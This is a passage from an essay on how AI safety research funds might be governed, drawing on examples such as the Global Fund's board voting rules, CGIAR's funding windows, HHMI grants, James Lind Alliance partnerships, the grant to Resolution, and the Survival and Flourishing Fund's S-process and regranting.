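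Another test concerned research the institute had funded. A study of 90 American cities by a team at Johns Hopkins University had estimated that daily deaths rose by 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. In 2002 the researchers found that the default settings of their statistical software had distorted the result. Stricter settings reduced the estimate to 0.27%, and a different method reduced it to 0.21%. The institute published the revised analyses in 2003, along with a review by outside experts.

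The first result helped the regulator and the second gave some comfort to industry, as one would hope from a funder that neither side controls. The two cases show that the institute published results that were awkward for each of its sponsors, but they were chosen because they are well known and can't show that every study was free of influence.

The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. The EPA and the car makers wanted roughly opposite things, so each had a reason to watch for bias towards the other. A government that hopes its AI industry will grow may want the same reassuring findings as the companies do. In that case, the two would share a point of view even if they split the bill, and the fund would need a third group with real power.

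### The Global Fund's board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria reserves voting seats on its board for the people its money is meant to help. The board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for private companies and one for foundations. The other group has seven for developing countries, two for nongovernmental organisations and one for communities living with the diseases.

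The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When all 20 members are present, that means seven of the ten votes in each group, so any four donors, or any four members of the other group, can block a motion even if the other 16 members support it.

The United States has historically supplied about a third of the Global Fund's money but has only one of the 20 votes on its board. Its influence is greater than its vote suggests because it can reduce its contributions. In 2025, when donors were slower to pay their pledges, the Global Fund cut about $1.4 billion from grants it had already allocated. Recipients could use their votes to influence how the board distributed the cuts, but not to replace the missing money. Shared control works much better when donors' pledges are binding.

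### How voting rules divide power

A donor's share of the votes can be a misleading guide to its power. Suppose donors A, B, C and D give 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent of a fund's money and hold the same shares of the votes. A motion needs more than half of the votes to pass.

The Banzhaf index measures each donor's power by counting decisive votes. First, list every combination of donors that can pass a motion. Then count the combinations in which a particular donor is decisive, meaning that the motion would fail if that donor switched sides. If donor *i* is decisive *dᵢ* times, its share of the power is

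$$B_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Seven combinations can pass a motion: AB, AC, AD, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is decisive in all of them, because B, C and D together have exactly 50% and a motion needs more than half. B is decisive only in AB, C only in AC, and D only in AD. A therefore has a veto and seven of the ten decisive votes, or 70% of the power. B, C and D have 10% each, even though B gives three times as much as C or D.

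Small changes in contributions can greatly change a donor's voting power. If A gave 49% and B gave 31%, the three smaller donors, including B, could together outvote A. A would lose its veto, and its share of the voting power would fall from 70% to 50%.

Now suppose the fund adds three members who give no money: a government scientist, a university researcher and someone from a consumer group. The table compares five rules, using the original contributions.

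| Rule for passing a motion | A | Each other donor | Each non-donor | Can donors pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of votes weighted by money | 70% | 10% | No vote | Yes |
| Three of four donors, one vote each | 25% | 25% | No vote | Yes |
| Four of all seven members, one vote each | 14% | 14% | 14% | Yes |
| Over half of weighted votes, plus two of three non-donors | 34% | 5% | 17% | No |
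| Three of four donors, plus two of three non-donors | 15% | 15% | 13% | No |

Under the third rule, the four donors can pass anything if they agree among themselves before each meeting, which leaves the other three members with no power. The index doesn't reflect this because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. The rule looks the fairest and would be the obvious choice on many boards, but here the donors are four AI companies, which could easily agree on many questions without meeting.

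A double majority, which requires separate majorities of donors and non-donors, prevents this. But it must be combined with equal votes among the donors. In the fourth row, A's share of the power falls to about half its initial level, but A can still block every motion. Only the last rule both removes A's veto and stops the donors from acting alone. It also stops the non-donors from spending the donors' money without the donors' agreement, which should make it easier for donors to accept.

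### What shared control is for

A double majority makes decisions harder to reach. The best reason to adopt one anyway is probably that people who distrust each other may then accept the research results. If a fund run by AI companies reports that a safety method works, critics can dismiss the finding without reading it. It is harder for them to do so if their own representatives helped choose the question and could have blocked a bad design.

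Different board members also notice different gaps. A competition regulator or a consumer group on the board would have a strong reason to propose a study of the market power of AI agents, a topic none of the AI funds clearly covers. An advisory committee could propose the same study, but donors can ignore advice without explaining why. They would have to bargain with board members whose votes they need.

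### Slow boards and safe topics

There is only weak evidence that mixed boards are slow, as their critics expect. The Global Fund began work in January 2002 and approved its first grants that April. The Alignment Project was faster than the AI Safety Fund, but one government body made most of the decisions, so this is poor evidence about shared control.

A board that approves 60 individual grants will be slow under almost any voting rule, but it needs only a few meetings if it votes on the agenda once a year and leaves the grants to reviewers. For emergencies, the board could let one donor and one non-donor member jointly approve grants of up to, say, $300,000 and report them at the next meeting.

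A greater worry is that a board may choose only topics that nobody opposes. Suppose each of the seven members independently has an 80% chance of supporting a proposed topic. The topic passes about 97% of the time under the simple four-of-seven rule, but about 73% of the time under the double majority in the last row. The gap will usually be wider for a topic that donors dislike, such as whether AI companies follow their own safety policies, because two of the four donors can block it even if everyone else supports it.

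A fund can reduce this problem by setting aside part of its budget for non-donors to control. In a $10 million fund, the full board might control $8 million under the double majority, while any two of the three non-donors could commit the other $2 million to topics within the fund's purpose. That would pay for four $500,000 studies that donors couldn't veto. Some donors would give less, but if the fund shrank to $9 million and the non-donors kept a fifth of it, they would still have $1.8 million for questions that might otherwise get no funding.

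Cautious agreement can also be useful. The Health Effects Institute takes no position on how strict pollution limits should be, which probably helped keep both sponsors paying. An AI fund could similarly study how often a monitoring system misses dangerous behaviour without advising a government on whether to allow the model. But members may start to treat a factual question as political because the answer might embarrass one of them.

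### Seats without influence

A donor can appear to share control while giving up very little by inviting one respected professor onto its board. Under simple majority rule, that professor can't block a decision alone. Even a veto may not help if the professor gets 300 pages of documents two days before a meeting and, unlike the company members, has no staff to read them.

The Global Fund helps pay for its recipient groups to consult their members and prepare for meetings. An AI safety fund could afford something similar. One full-time analyst shared by three non-donor board members, at $150,000 a year, would take 1.5% of a $10 million annual budget. Non-donor members should also be able to put topics on the board's agenda, so that they can propose good ideas as well as vote down bad ones.

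Voting records are the best way to tell whether non-donors' seats give them real influence. If the non-donors have never changed a topic, delayed a decision or lost a vote in several years, either all the members agree unusually often or the real decisions happen elsewhere.

### Who speaks for the public

Governments have the clearest claim to represent the public, since voters can remove many of them. But the Alignment Project's government backers are Britain, Canada and Australia, while the risks it studies could affect people everywhere. Governments also have their own interests in AI, so a minister's appointee may represent a department more than the public.

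Campaign groups can speak for people whom governments neglect, but nobody elects them, and many depend on a few foundations. If a foundation with a donor seat also pays most of a campaign group's budget, it could influence both the donor and non-donor votes needed for a double majority. A fund could refuse a non-donor seat to anyone whose organisation gets more than a tenth of its income from the fund's donors. In a field with so few funders, that would rule out many experienced people, so the fund might have to set a higher limit at first and publish the figures.

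Letting the existing board choose new members is simple, but boards tend to choose people they are comfortable with. The Global Fund instead lets each group of countries or organisations choose its own representative. This works only if the groups already exist and are reasonably well organised. People living with HIV had built strong organisations long before the Global Fund began, but AI affects almost everyone, and most of those people don't belong to any group that could elect a representative.

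Choosing ordinary citizens by lottery avoids some of these problems. A panel of 50 people could hear from companies, researchers and critics over several weekends, then rank broad funding priorities, such as preventing biological attacks and studying emotional dependence on AI. The panel couldn't sensibly judge a cryptography proposal, so it would be better suited to setting priorities than to choosing grants. The experts who brief it would also have a lot of influence, so the fund would need to let opposing experts write the briefing together.

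A new fund could have a different body appoint each of its three non-donor members, so that no one body would choose the majority. A scientific academy might choose the researcher, a public regulator might choose the government scientist, and a citizens' panel might choose the third member from a list of volunteers. Each would serve one fixed term, which the donors couldn't renew or cut short. The fund would also need substitutes for members who recuse themselves. If approval requires two of the three non-donor votes, two recusals on the same topic would block any approval, and that could happen often in a field this small.

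## Letting the recipients set the agenda

Recipient-led funding lets the people who will do the research choose the questions, rather than having a mixed board decide for them. It can take the form of unrestricted grants, open calls with no set topics, or a list of priorities that researchers or affected people agree on.

Donors keep some influence over the agenda in each case, though it is easier to miss than a list of topics in a call.

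| Arrangement | Who names the question | What the fund still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | The recipient's leaders | Who gets the money, and whether to renew it |
| Open call with no set topics | Each applicant | Who reviews, and what counts as a good proposal |
| Collective priorities | A group of researchers or affected people | Who joins the group, and whether to pay for the answers |

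### Scientists with long, free funding

The best evidence for giving researchers freedom comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints scientists instead of funding projects. Its investigators got five-year terms, could change direction when they liked, and faced a fairly lenient first review. The NIH mostly awards three- to five-year grants for projects that scientists have described in advance, and it is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

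*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists who joined HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so the study gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. It then compared how each group's work changed over time.

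An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. If similar scientists on ordinary grants would have published 1,000 papers, ten of them in the most-cited 1%, the HHMI scientists would have published 1,390, with about 20 in that group. The share of top papers would rise from 1% to 1.4%, so the extra top papers did not come only from publishing more. HHMI investigators also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the least-cited work they had done before their appointment. This is some evidence that they took bigger risks, since more flops would be surprising if HHMI had only been good at spotting rising stars.

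HHMI also gives its investigators prestige and generous budgets, and the study can't separate their effects from that of freedom. HHMI's selectors may also have seen promise that didn't show up in publication records.

The general result, that proven researchers take more risks when one bad year won't end their funding, probably carries over to AI safety, but the 96% figure probably doesn't. HHMI's investigators had university posts to fall back on, whereas a small AI safety nonprofit may have to close if its main idea fails. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research made an AI system safer, and five years is a long time to wait for results in this field. A fund could get better evidence by choosing its grantees as usual and then randomly assigning them either unrestricted money or project grants.

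### The price of changing a scientist's topic

If donors set the topics instead, they need researchers willing to work on them. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied NIH calls that set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as childhood brain tumours. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

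Myers also used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change what they study. Scientists would expect about $4 million for a 30% change, a common size in his data. That is far more than the NIH pays under any of its usual types of grant. The money on offer affected who applied, but how closely the call matched a scientist's earlier work mattered much more, according to the American Economic Association.

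At $4 million per scientist, the AI Safety Fund's entire $12 million would persuade three to change subjects. The Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000 is far below the amount needed for one, yet the project drew over 800 applications for an agenda that included cryptography and game theory. Perhaps theorists can change subjects cheaply because they have no laboratory to re-equip, or perhaps many applicants used the language of AI alignment to describe work they were already doing. The AI Security Institute could find out by comparing the winners' papers from before and after their grants, as Myers did.

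Funders can still set topics. Myers (2020) found in the published version of *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. A temporary change of subject might also be enough for an urgent question about AI. But a call mostly attracts people who already work close to its topic. If nobody does, the fund will probably have to train newcomers or pay established researchers to retrain. Myers knew of no grant whose only purpose was to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. An AI safety fund could try such a grant cheaply by paying a good cryptographer a year's salary to learn the field.

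### Questions from patients, carers and clinicians

When researchers choose what to study on their own, they may neglect questions that matter to everyone else. To correct this in medicine, the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative started in 2004, runs priority-setting partnerships. The Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* explains that these bring patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition, so that funders know what matters to the people who need the research.

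A partnership begins with a steering group that represents patients, carers and clinicians equally. Organisations with a commercial interest in the topic can't pay for the process. The group surveys people with experience of the condition about what they want research to answer. One partnership collected 323 questions from 58 people, and another collected 8,227 from 2,587. The group merges the questions into a list of perhaps 40 to 70 and removes any that research has already answered. A second survey cuts the list to between 20 and 30.

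About 30 people then meet to choose the top ten. According to Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, they rank the questions alone beforehand, then discuss and rank them again in small groups. The organisers combine the groups' rankings during the day, and the whole group agrees on the final list. The partnership then publishes the list and tries to persuade funders to act on it.

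Combining ranks favours questions that everyone finds acceptable. Suppose three groups rank four questions, and each puts a different question first but all put the same question second. The shared second choice has ranks that add up to 6. Each other question is ranked first by at most one group and third or lower by the rest, so its ranks add up to at least 7. The shared second choice wins with the lowest total, although no group thought it was the most important. Discussion can change this result, but a fund that wants some unpopular questions on its agenda should probably let each group keep one of its first choices.

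*Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, an interview study by Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), warns that the way a partnership chooses its top ten questions may influence which ones make the list. It recommends that partnerships report these uncertainties along with the list. Participation also takes time and energy, which very ill people may not have.

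The method would suit some AI topics better than others. For research on emotional dependence on chatbots, a fund could bring together users, their families and therapists. It is much less clear who should represent the people that a rogue deployment inside an AI company might harm. The partnerships also have no money of their own, so funders can ignore the top ten. A pooled fund could make the list binding by promising, before the process starts, to spend a quarter of its budget on the topics listed.

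### Applicants who award the grants

In participatory grantmaking, people from the community a fund serves decide who gets the money. Recipients have voting seats on the Global Fund's board, whereas participatory grantmakers usually award individual grants as well.

Donors typically give a fixed sum and agree only on its broad purpose and the legal limits. The administrator recruits a panel from the community and pays members for their time. The panel sets its priorities and the standards for judging applications. Staff remove ineligible applications, and members score the rest and choose the winners together, sitting out decisions about groups they belong to. New members take over after a year or two. Some funds have no panel. FRIDA, an international fund for young feminist groups, has let applicants vote on one another's proposals.

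Most writing on participatory grantmaking describes the process, and good comparisons of what its grants achieve seem to be scarce. The strongest argument for the method is legitimacy, because people may accept a decision more readily if their peers made it. In AI safety, it would probably work best for small grants on harms that a community knows first-hand. A panel of chatbot users could judge a proposal to support people who have become dependent on chatbots, but would need a lot of help with a proposal about training methods.

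### CGIAR's pool and its earmarked channels

All of these methods need donors who will give without naming a topic or a recipient. CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres, has spent years trying to find enough of them. Independent scientists once strongly influenced its priorities. As donors put more conditions on their gifts, the network went from science-driven to donor-driven, in the words of a World Bank evaluation. The Bank, itself a donor, had contributed to this by matching other donors' gifts whether or not they supported the network's shared priorities. Each centre increasingly raised money from particular donors for particular purposes, which made it harder for the network to follow a common scientific strategy.

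In 2010 CGIAR created a common fund, originally planned as a single pool. Some donors wanted to choose which programmes they supported, partly because their money came from budgets for things like forestry or health, so CGIAR added a second channel, or "window". Others wanted to keep supporting particular centres while still counting as donors to the fund, which made them eligible for its council, so CGIAR added a third window that was supposed to be temporary. Donors could also bypass the fund and pay centres directly.

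The shares in the table come from CGIAR's (2016) history of the fund. The dollar amounts are those shares multiplied by the fund's total receipts, which were $385 million in 2011 and $556 million in 2015.

| Channel | What the donor chooses | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | Nothing narrower than the whole portfolio | 66% ($254 million) | 22% ($122 million) |
| Window 2 | A research programme | 18% ($69 million) | 22% ($122 million) |
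| Window 3 | A centre or project | 16% ($62 million) | 55% ($306 million) |

The fund grew by 44%, but its unearmarked pool shrank by about half. When anyone suggested closing the "temporary" third window, donors objected strongly.

Earmarking may have brought in new money. CGIAR's total spending grew faster after the fund began than in the previous five years, while direct gifts to centres stayed at around $500 million a year. But some of the earmarked money came out of the shared windows. In 2015, for example, the United States moved about a third of its Window 2 money to Window 3 to target particular activities. The shared windows also paid for work that project donors often do not fund, such as monitoring and evaluation, according to CGIAR's *Financial highlights* (2021).

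CGIAR later gave donors less choice by closing Window 2 in 2022 and moving that money into Window 1. CGIAR (2023) reported that pooled funding rose from $160 million a year in 2018–20 to more than $310 million in 2023, or from 21% to 34% of the total, with little effect on direct gifts. The closure can't explain all of this growth, but it doesn't seem to have driven donors away at first.

CGIAR nevertheless brought Window 2 back for 2025. In its 2026 budget, CGIAR (2025) expected $201.7 million in new money for the two shared windows, down from $300.6 million in the previous year's budget. Donors had earmarked 46% of the $201.7 million. Several governments were cutting foreign aid, which probably explains more of the fall than the return of earmarking does. Still, only about $104 million was left for the portfolio as a whole, less than half of what Window 1 received in 2011.

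Donors on CGIAR's council approved the programme budgets, so it is only partly a case of recipient-led funding. It is better evidence that donors drift towards the option that gives them more control when a fund offers them both. CGIAR made this easier by letting earmarked gifts count towards a council seat. A working group has since proposed a seat for every donor whose weighted contributions, still including earmarked and direct gifts, reach a threshold (Mendes, 2025, *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*). An AI safety fund could count only unearmarked money towards seats and votes from the start.

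### The grant to Resolution

A donor can leave the research to the recipient and still attach conditions to the money, as Coefficient Giving did with its $160 million grant to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit. Resolution describes $108 million as the base of the grant and the other $52 million, about a third of the total, as conditional on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. Those conditions tie funding to Resolution's growth and don't specify a research topic.

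This gives Resolution a lot of freedom for a while. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If 60 people cost $600,000 a year each, including computing, the base would last three years. But Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, so Resolution can ignore its donor's opinions much more easily in the first year than in the last. It plans to raise larger sums from a mix of sources after it has shown some success.

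Resolution's founders had already said what they would study, so Coefficient Giving didn't have to tell them. Resolution's launch announcement set out a plan to use mathematical theory, along with experiments, to find principled reasons to expect an AI system that behaves well in testing to behave well elsewhere, and to automate much of this research with AI. The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" and partly to avoid the narrow range of approaches that Irving had criticised there.

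A donor who thinks that theory won't be ready in time would pick a different team, such as Redwood Research, which specialises in AI control. Coefficient Giving supports both teams, with more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The relative size of such grants still has much the same effect on the field as a list of priorities in a call for proposals, except that applicants and critics can read a call and argue with it.

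The donor's size makes this decision more important. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Rough public estimates suggest that this is more than half of what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety plan to give. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving also sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job, and this sets the agenda even if every grant is unrestricted.

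There is a good case for working this way. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, far less than the AI Safety Fund's second round. A committee with many interests to satisfy might never have made such a large bet on theory. But Coefficient Giving would need to publish which other approaches it considered, and why it gave them less, for outsiders to judge that bet.

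A grant this large also affects groups that had no part in the decision. Resolution acknowledges that the field is short of experienced researchers and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, so a smaller group could lose its best researcher to Resolution and have to train a replacement itself.

### Friends and rivals

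Critics of recipient-led funding worry about self-dealing, and in AI safety they have good reason to. Many people who could judge a proposal on alignment theory have worked with the applicant, want to hire the applicant, or are competing for the same money.

Assigning applications at random may not stop applicants to a participatory fund from trading favours when they score one another. If 30 groups apply and each scores five other applications chosen at random, about 13 pairs of groups would score each other on average. The administrator can rule out such pairs when it assigns the applications. Friendships and larger circles of groups that help one another are harder to deal with, so the fund should also publish the scores and bring in some judges from neighbouring fields.

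Donor control doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because donors hire their grant-makers and advisers from the same small field. A donor's employee usually has less to gain from a particular grant than a fellow applicant does, but may be just as fond of a former colleague.

### Established researchers and their methods

Honest researchers can still favour the methods they know. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of biology after a leading scientist died unexpectedly early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader. AI safety is a younger field whose leaders have had less time to entrench themselves, but the overlap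 between the Alignment Project's agenda-writers and Resolution's founders suggests that a few people can still dominate it.

Resolution hopes to preserve variety by giving its research directors substantial freedom over their teams' direction and hiring. That should help with disagreements about method, though the directors all report to Irving and share the organisation's general aims. A fund can get more variety by supporting rival organisations and by reserving some money for people who have never had a grant in the field. It might also ask a critic of each large recipient's approach to help review the renewal.

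### Work that governments need

A regulator may need someone to run the same hacking test on every new model within two weeks of its release. Few researchers would choose to do this, because after the first few models the test is unlikely to produce an interesting paper. Myers points out that science rewards being first and being admired, so scientists' preferences can differ from what society wants.

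Researchers may notice a danger before any government thinks to ask about it, which is the usual argument for letting them set the agenda. But letting them do so doesn't ensure that routine tests get done. The NIH uses both kinds of grant, and an AI fund could do the same, with an open budget for researchers' own questions and contracts for tests that somebody needs by a certain date. Separate budgets would keep a minister's urgent request from using up the money for exploratory work.

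### Judging a recipient that sets its own goals

A funder can compare the results of a project grant with the proposal. An unrestricted grant may have no proposal to compare them with, and a recipient that sets its own goals can pick ones it has already met. Donors are right to worry about this. A history of CGIAR warned that the group's common pool wouldn't last if it supported poor performance, or even appeared to.

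A fund can instead judge several years of work together. Each year the recipient would publish what it tried, what it gave up and why. Towards the end of the grant, a panel that the donor didn't choose would assess the whole record. The review shouldn't come too early, because HHMI's scientists produced more flops as well as more successes, and a fund that reviewed similar researchers after a year might see mostly the flops. But the panel should report a year before the money runs out, so that a recipient that loses its grant has time to look for other donors before it has to lay anyone off.

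## Choosing among proposals

A fund can have a good agenda and still pay for the wrong research, because an agenda only determines which proposals may compete. Suppose a board wants half of the money to go to studies of how AI companies behave, but the administrator sends every proposal to reviewers who specialise in training methods. They will probably give higher scores to the kind of work they know. If the fund then pays for the highest-scoring proposals, the share going to company studies might be a tenth instead of half, without anyone voting to change the agenda. The top ten priorities from a priority-setting partnership could lose funding for the same reason.

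The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to Jaan Tallinn, had a mild version of this problem in 2025. It ran a main track and two special ones, on fairness and freedom, and estimated that the assessors on each special track would direct $2 million to $4 million. The three freedom assessors directed $13.99 million and the three fairness assessors $1.8 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Assessors could support proposals from any track, so the totals by subject were quite different. Proposals flagged only for fairness got $3.6 million, and those flagged only for freedom got $1.11 million. The $2 million to $4 million range was only an estimate, but an applicant who relied on it would have badly misjudged who would control the money.

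The simplest protection is to divide the budget by topic before applications arrive and publish each topic's success rate. If 3% of the proposals on one topic succeed and 15% of the rest do, the board should find out whether those proposals were weak or the fund chose the wrong reviewers.

### Expert panels and lotteries

On a typical panel, two or three experts read each proposal and score its importance, methods and team. The panel discusses the stronger proposals and members revise their scores. The administrator then averages the scores, ranks the proposals and funds them in that order until the money runs out. With 120 applicants and money for 14 grants, a team with an average of 7.8 might lose to one with 7.9.

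Reviewers can disagree widely about the merits of good proposals. Pier and colleagues copied the NIH's review procedures with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH applications*, 2018). Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. All 25 applications had won NIH funding, some only after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. They would presumably have agreed more about bad ones.

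Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied proposals across the full range of quality. They repeatedly resampled panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder to see how the results would change with slightly different panels. Of the 620 proposals that won grants, 255 won in every resample and the other 365, or 59%, sometimes lost. Of all 2,705 proposals, 1,662 never won. The method treats all disagreement as noise, although some members may have noticed real faults that others missed. Still, panels seem to be much better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

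A partial lottery relies on panels to identify the strongest and weakest proposals, which they do well, and chooses at random among those they can't separate. Suppose the panel with money for 14 grants finds eight proposals that are clearly the best, 92 that clearly shouldn't win, and 20 that it can't separate. The fund pays for the eight and draws six of the 20 at random, giving each a 30% chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots this way when it can't separate proposals near the funding line. New Zealand's Health Research Council has gone further since 2013, drawing lots among all exploratory grant proposals that pass a basic check.

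A lottery also makes it harder for a donor to influence close decisions, where informal pressure is most likely to change the outcome and least likely to be noticed. But the panel still chooses which proposals enter the draw, and it will leave out any that every reviewer dislikes, so a lottery does little for very unusual work. Some funders instead give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal whatever the others think. The fund should publish the number of proposals in the draw each year. If the number keeps growing, the panel may be avoiding hard judgements, and if it shrinks to two or three, the lottery has little effect on which proposals are funded.

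Neither method reduces the work of applying. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day on the form, and together spend more time than the fellowship pays for. At three days each, the 800 or more first applications that the UK AI Security Institute received for the Alignment Project would have taken about ten years of work. In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand scheme, most said that the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent applying, although it might seem to give them less reason to polish a proposal. Asking for short first applications, and full proposals only from a shortlist, saves time more reliably.

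The Laude Institute, founded by the venture capitalist Andy Konwinski, gives eight finalist teams $250,000 each and six months to develop a project before they compete for $10 million in longer-term funding. This should help reviewers, who then have some results to judge. Bak-Coleman objects that the programme, which combines technology money with $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation, favours topics that industry prefers. If the call for proposals is biased in this way, a better contest wouldn't fix it.

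### The S-process

Panels usually combine opinions into one ranking. The S-process, which SFF developed with others, gives each assessor a share of the money, so they don't have to agree. Each assessor states how much good the first dollar to a project would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. A program then simulates the assessors taking turns to give out small sums. On each turn, the money goes to the project where, by that assessor's estimates, it would do the most good given what the project has already received.

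Suppose three assessors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each have $300,000 and are considering two projects. One would build a monitor for AI agents, and the other would study whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. The table shows how much good each assessor thinks each additional $100,000 would do.

| Project | Assessor | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
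| Monitor | Ana | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Monitor | Ben | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Monitor | Chloe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Company study | Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Company study | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company study | Chloe | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

On their first two turns, Ana and Ben give to the monitor and Chloe gives to the study. The monitor then has $400,000 and the study has $200,000. Ana rates another $100,000 at 1 for the monitor and 4 for the study, so she gives her last $100,000 to the study. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the monitor and Chloe gives hers to the study. The monitor ends up with $500,000 and the study with $400,000.

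Ben thinks the study is worthless, but he can't block it. On a panel that averaged opinions, his zero would have lowered the score for the study's first $100,000 to 5.3, and with a pass mark of 6, the study would have been rejected. Because critics can't block a proposal, the S-process is unusually open to work that most experts dislike.

The donor can still eliminate it by choosing whom to follow, even if nobody's opinion of either project changes. If the donor decides not to follow Chloe and keeps her $300,000, Ana and Ben still give the monitor $500,000, but the study gets only $100,000.

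At SFF, the donor makes that choice late in the process and can adjust the final amounts. Shapira (2026), one of that year's assessors, wrote in an appeal for applicants, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, that what gets funded "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities". That is reasonable for one person giving away his own money, but a pooled fund with AI companies among its donors would need a different rule, such as fixing each assessor's budget before anyone judges a proposal. SFF already gives some weight to a simulated assessor that averages everyone's opinions equally, but in 2025 that assessor accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million.

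*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a newer version of the process, a platform where several donors can follow assessors, choose projects themselves, or do both. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to get $200,000, they pay $150,000 and $50,000. If the smaller donor wants it to get $240,000, that donor pays the last $40,000 alone. This gives donors less reason to wait for somebody else to pay first. Habryka expected a first round of about $20 million, and Lightcone Commons has since announced its first grants.

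### What assessors say about it

SFF asked its 12 assessors to spend 30 hours each on the 2026 round, which had $20 million to $40 million to give away. That is between $56,000 and $111,000 for each hour of assessment. One assessor complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the required tasks alone took much longer than 30 hours. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate them for interest, which allows 18 seconds each at 200 applications. This assessor read none of the applications in full, and said that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. The head of the organisation that runs SFF replied that assessors had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. Even then, 30 hours would allow 36 minutes for each, leaving no time for meetings.

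Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, largely agreed after his fourth SFF round. He had sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time, and he thought the process was breaking down under the number of applications, though his overall opinion of it remained positive. He was about to become an assessor for Lightcone Commons, which lets assessors ignore subjects they don't know, but his complaints about SFF match those of a colleague who was much more critical.

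Tired assessors are likely to enter curves that don't reflect their views. In the 2026 round, one assessor's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the assessor changed some of them after a colleague objected. Applicants can also exploit a simple curve, because asking for more can bring in more money for the same work. Suppose the value of a dollar starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to zero at the amount requested. After the first $100,000, the next dollar is worth 5 if the applicant asked for $200,000 and 7.5 if the same applicant asked for $400,000. An administrator can check whether inflated requests are being rewarded by comparing grants with requests after allowing for team size.

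Judging proposals only by what the next dollar would achieve creates another bad incentive. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) warned that it rewards organisations for putting their most valuable work at risk rather than protecting it. A group that has already paid for its best project looks like a worse use of money than one that has left its best project unfunded.

Assessors may also recommend what they think donors want. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that competition makes this worse, because assessors must persuade donors to follow them. Habryka replies that competing assessors also criticise one another, whereas a foundation's staff tend to present a united front to protect their shared reputation. Both effects seem real, but Lightcone Commons strengthens the incentive to please donors by paying assessors 2% of the money that follows their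 recommendations. An assessor who persuades donors to allocate another $2 million on their advice earns an extra $40,000. A pooled fund could instead pay every assessor the same hourly rate.

### Regranting

In regranting, a fund gives individuals in the field their own budgets to give away. Manifund, an online funding platform, lets its regrantors choose grants independently, publishes the grants, and can complete a grant within days. It made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000, though not all of them came from regrantors.

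Regranting suits small grants because a long review can cost more than the grant. A regrantor may also know that a promising researcher is about to take another job, or that the team behind an impressive proposal rarely finishes anything. Without that knowledge, a fund depends more on what applicants write about themselves.

Regranting makes it much easier for an unusual project to find a backer. If each of ten regrantors independently has a 10% chance of liking a project, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A panel that needed six of the ten to agree would almost never fund it. But a dangerous project that each regrantor has a 10% chance of mistaking for a good one is just as likely to find a backer. A fund that might support research on biological weapons or hacking therefore needs someone who can stop a grant on safety grounds. That person should have to give reasons and should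 not be able to reject a project for being strange or badly designed.

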